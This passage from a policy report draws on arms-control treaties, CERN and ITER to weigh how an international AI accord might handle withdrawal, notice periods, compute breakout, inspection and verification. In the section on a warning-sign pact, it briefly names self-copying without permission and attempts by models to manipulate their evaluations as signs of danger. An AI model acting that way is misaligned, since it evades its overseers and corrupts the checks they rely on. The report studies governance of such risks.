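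CERN's break with Russia was much less disruptive than a break at ITER would be. At CERN, Russia was a non-member whose agreement had an end date, and it mostly helped to run and upgrade machines that already worked. At ITER, it is a party to a treaty that gives the others no right to expel it, and it is making parts that the unfinished reactor needs. Most of CERN's members are EU states, which also pay for ITER through Euratom, so different attitudes to the war are unlikely to explain why CERN ended cooperation and ITER did not. The comparison is not enough to tell whether the legal terms or the amount of disruption mattered more. The disruption also depended on timing. In 2002 and 2003, Russia was still delivering parts for one of the collider's detectors, machined from more than a million old Soviet naval shell casings. If the break had come then, CERN would have faced a choice more like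 ITER's.

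## How far these lessons carry over to AI

The five cases concerned missiles, nuclear material and large machines. Governments mostly owned these, took years to build them and could usually find them later. AI changes much faster, private companies develop it, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it. A lead in AI might also be worth more than a lead in missiles, and AI chips have many ordinary uses. Some of these differences weaken the lessons, and others make them more pressing.

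### How much changes during a notice period

METR, a nonprofit organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks their "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that holds, horizons will grow about tenfold a year.

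| Notice period | Where it appears | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | NPT, New START | 1.8-fold |
| Four months | Finke's proposal for AI | 2.2-fold |
| Six months | ABM and INF treaties | 3.2-fold |
| Twelve months | MIRI's draft for AI | Tenfold |
| Two years | Article 50, which Britain used to leave Euratom | About 100-fold |

The exact pace is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. A 10% change would turn the tenfold growth into something between eightfold and thirteenfold. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which gives a sevenfold rise in a year.

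Increasing an AI model's time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters less now that METR's figures for leading models are in the tens of hours, because the irregularity is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes.

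A more serious objection is that the benchmark may not reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. But even at the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported in 2025, a horizon would more than triple in a year.

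The trend also describes companies racing without limits. A state that obeyed an accord would improve more slowly, so the table shows roughly what a state could gain by returning to normal development on the day it gave notice. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. A side that raced through a six-month notice period while the other obeyed would gain about as much ground as now separates the two countries.

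In the missile cases, short notice was tolerable because weapons took so long to build. After the INF Treaty ended, for example, the United States took nearly five years to send a launcher to the Philippines, so its rivals had time to respond after the notice period as well as during it. If a country withdrew from an AI accord, the other parties might not have that extra time.

### Breakout in hours

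Breakout time depends on how many chips the leaver has. At an H100's 10¹⁵ operations per second and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP,

time to reach the limit = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵) seconds

The table also gives times at 40% use, a more realistic rate for training.

| H100-equivalent chips | At full use | At 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (the most MIRI allows outside monitored sites) | 2 years | 5 years |
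| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 7 hours |

INF inspectors reached a base within nine hours of choosing it. A site with 100,000 chips could have finished a forbidden training run by then.

Crossing the limit would not necessarily produce dangerous AI. According to Scher and colleagues, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the limit. They write that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they set the limit low for that reason. A run a thousand times larger than the limit would occupy 100,000 chips for nearly four months at full use, or nine and a half months at 40%. If danger starts at that scale, twelve months' notice would protect the other parties as long as the withdrawing party obeyed the limit until it left. If the withdrawing party started the run on the day it gave notice, the run would finish before the notice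 period ended.

A notice period before withdrawal protects the other members only if someone removes, locks or monitors the leaver's hardware. Removal offers the most protection, because a state left with clusters of 16 chips would need years for even one training run at the compute limit. But it requires the leaver's cooperation, as under MIRI's Article XV. Locks would not need that cooperation, but chips that other parties can switch off are not yet in use. Monitoring is the easiest to arrange, but it has to be continuous and only provides a warning.

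A warning may be enough between members with similar computing power. If the other members have kept their chips in monitored data centres, they can also resume training within hours. After the ABM and INF treaties ended, by contrast, any state that wanted to match the other's new weapons needed years to build them. Fast breakout is most dangerous to members that have dismantled their hardware or never had much.

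### Private companies hold the technology

In the arms treaties, governments made promises about weapons they owned. An AI accord would bind governments, but companies would have to carry it out and open their sites to inspectors. Those companies guard their secrets from one another as well as from foreign states.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how difficult inspection could be. Its evaluators examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American developer, which had the right to redact non-public information from the report. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The comparison is imperfect, because a treaty inspector could report in confidence to governments and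 rely on national law to get access. Even so, Anthropic had invited these evaluators, who came from its own country, and a Chinese inspector would worry it more.

Shlomit Wagman, who formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong model for this reason. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes a system like the FATF's. It would turn a few shared norms into criteria about outcomes, and panels of public and private experts would judge whether states and companies met them. Those that complied would get market access, and the rest would face rising costs. The FATF did not wait for governments to ratify a treaty before it shaped rules for cryptocurrency, which more than 120 countries have adopted.

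The finance model shows that governments can impose common duties on rival companies. It is less clear whether the penalties would work on the largest powers. A bank that loses access to foreign markets loses much of its business, but the United States and China each have large AI companies with big home markets. Wagman accepts that an understanding between the two countries would be essential and wants a wider coalition such as the G20 to add pressure.

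Companies also affect whether governments stay in agreements. At ITER and CERN, firms with contracts gave governments a reason to remain, and in Austria scientists and businesses helped to stop a withdrawal. An accord that limited training would cost AI companies money, so many of them would gain from its end. Finke expects them to work hard to satisfy the tests for relaxing the limits, whether or not the risks had fallen. If they expected a fixed-term accord to lapse, they could spend its last months preparing for a surge. But Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed in early 2026 that they would prefer slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

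### A finished model is easy to copy

The Soviet Union corrected its breach of the ABM Treaty by demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar, and satellites could confirm the demolition. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the two sides destroy missiles. An AI developer that broke an accord could not correct its breach in the same way, because nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy of the model.

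A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model for a small number of users. They would need years to train a model at the limit, but could run a much larger one that somebody had already trained. Running thousands of copies at once would still need a large data centre, so removing hardware would remain useful after a model leaked.

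Early detection of a breach therefore matters more than it did for missiles. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that detecting a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he calls for records from the chips during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that rise in steps. The United States needed more than five years of talks to get the Soviet Union to give up one radar, which would be too slow for an AI accord.

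The lesson from shared facilities is also weaker for AI because models can be copied. When Spain left CERN in 1969, it could not take the accelerators with it, but a member leaving a joint AI project could take copies of the models unless the project kept them away from national staff.

### When a lead may be decisive

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits partly because each could destroy the other, and a few hundred more missiles would not have changed that. Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint, because a large enough lead might become permanent. The side that was behind would welcome an accord that gave it warning of the leader's plans, but the leader would have no reason to accept one.

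Daley therefore considers a smaller bargain, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but do not cap them. Both might want this if they expected development to continue, thought a small lead would not last, and believed the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh any gain from secrecy. This bargain resembles the 1988 agreement on notifying missile tests, which Russia said it would keep even after suspending New START. That agreement has lasted partly because it requires so little, as Downs and colleagues would point out.

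Beliefs about the danger could matter more than the size of the lead. If both governments thought that superintelligence would escape anyone's control, neither would see an advantage in building it first. Finke assumes that governments will come to see AI much as they saw nuclear war in the 1960s, when President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. He thinks such fear persuaded states to accept nuclear inspections they would otherwise have considered too costly and intrusive.

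Governments have not reached that point with AI. Trump rejected global regulation in November, although his administration is discussing AI incidents with China. This difference strengthens the sceptics' lesson, because an accord's terms will matter little to a government that believes it can win outright.

### Chips that do many things

The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missile, so a single confirmed sighting proved a violation. An AI accord could not ban chips in the same way, since one data centre may serve customers, run scientific research and support intelligence agencies. It would have to count permitted activity, as New START did with warheads, but calculations leave no visible trace.

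Daley borrows a comparison from political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres fall between the two. Their size and power use help inspectors find them, but an inspector who checks what the chips are doing may also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

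This is the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control generally, and Daley argues that in AI it feeds on itself:

1. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The other side is then less certain that the government is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the accord cite that uncertainty and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

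Better technology does not necessarily stop the cycle. AI tools that help find hidden training runs can also uncover secrets in records that look harmless, so a government has to consider what future tools might extract from the data it hands over today.

The test-ban talks of 1963 show how politics enters step 3. Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three, and neither number came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban also stressed that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the two sides signed that year, left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. AI negotiators might similarly limit only the very large training runs that they can check.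 They would have to revise the rule often, because models can now gain abilities by using more computing time on each answer, without a new training run.

Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and that the inspected side be able to check what they recorded. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of that other information in six limited tasks, but not against a determined state. Daley also wants governments and companies to test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades developing verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and there will not be that much time for AI.

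Most countries want AI chips for ordinary economic uses, while few have such a need for intermediate-range missiles. An accord that controlled the chip supply could offer members access they would not want to lose. The case for penalizing withdrawal is therefore stronger for AI than it was for the arms treaties.

### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman proposes a pact that would work even though, he assumes, Washington and Beijing will not trust each other or share values. They would agree on warning signs that AI was nearing a catastrophic ability, such as copying itself without permission, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop when the signs appeared. This would replace negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of development. The signs might include AI doing much more of the research on new AI, more attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or an unusual rise in computing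 use. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible. He aims to make discovery likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that each side is better off complying.

Governments should be more willing to sign under this plan because they would give up little at first. But their compliance in quiet years would be weak evidence of what they would do once a warning sign appeared, when the accord would require a pause and the leader would lose the most from it.

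The warning signs would also be hard to measure. An accord might require a pause when models reached a time horizon of 100 hours. ErnestScribbler finds that one plausible error in the human completion times could shift METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pause might then start at a true horizon of 43 hours or not until 230. At the current pace, that is about four months too early or too late, and each government would argue for the measurement that suited it. The United States and Russia could not agree on the range of one cruise missile, which is much simpler to define than a model's time horizon.

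Computing use is easier to check than the other signs, which are mostly found inside companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators in AI companies. Wagman notes that this would help control a company but would not show Washington what was happening in a Chinese one. A pact might therefore rely on computing use first and add other signs as both sides learned to measure them.

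### What five cases cannot show

Each of the five accords lost a member or partner at some stage, which most treaties never do, so they are not a representative sample. Studying them closely can show how withdrawals happen, but not how often they happen or how much a given clause changes the odds of one.

Both arms treaties ended. Each had two parties, banned something that at least one party came to want, and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. The three agreements that continue have many members and provide services or machines. Because the two groups differ in several ways at once, comparing them cannot separate the effect of the notice period from that of the subject or the number of parties.

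Any judgement about what would have happened under different terms, such as a three-year notice period in the ABM Treaty or a rule letting Euratom expel Russia from ITER, is also a guess. The order of events is somewhat better evidence. Yugoslavia gave CERN notice exactly when its ban on leaving ended, and American officials waited until the ABM Treaty had lapsed before breaking ground in Alaska. Both cases suggest that exit terms affect when states act, but not that they keep a state in for good.

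Several decisions to withdraw had more than one sufficient cause. Russia's violation and China's missiles both gave the United States a reason to leave the INF Treaty, and documents rarely show how much weight leaders gave to each. Much of the evidence about Russia's violation comes from American intelligence, and the Russian archives that might explain it are closed.

The five accords are also all ones that states signed, so they show little about which terms would have prevented agreement. That may be the more urgent question for AI, since no accord yet limits how powerful a model anyone may train.

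| Design choice | Evidence for it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Term:** a few years, renewable, with limits that the parties can revise | CERN could end its Russian agreement without proving a breach; AI may outgrow any fixed limit | New START expired with no successor; companies could prepare for the end date |
| **Notice:** several months, with monitoring throughout | The United States obeyed the ABM Treaty during its notice period; Britain used its notice period to replace Euratom's safeguards | INF notice restrained neither side; AI abilities could grow tenfold in a year |
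| **Duties after exit:** remove or lock large chip clusters | A state with only 16-chip clusters would need years to reach MIRI's limit; ITER's construction debt makes leaving less attractive | No case tested dismantling by a departing great power; copied models would remain |
| **Inspection period:** as long as the limits last, and continuous at large sites | INF inspections ended in 2001, and Russia probably began work on a banned missile within a few years | INF inspectors could not have seen that missile anyway; war and politics stopped New START's inspections |
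| **Dispute body:** a standing commission with technical experts and short deadlines | The ABM Treaty's commission settled many ambiguous cases | Neither superpower commission could rule against a party; AI disputes may need answers in days |
| **Shared assets:** joint data centres and models that members keep needing | The United States returned to ITER, Spain to CERN and Switzerland to Fusion for Energy | Chips age within a few years, and a leaver may copy the models; CERN has never lost a large contributor |
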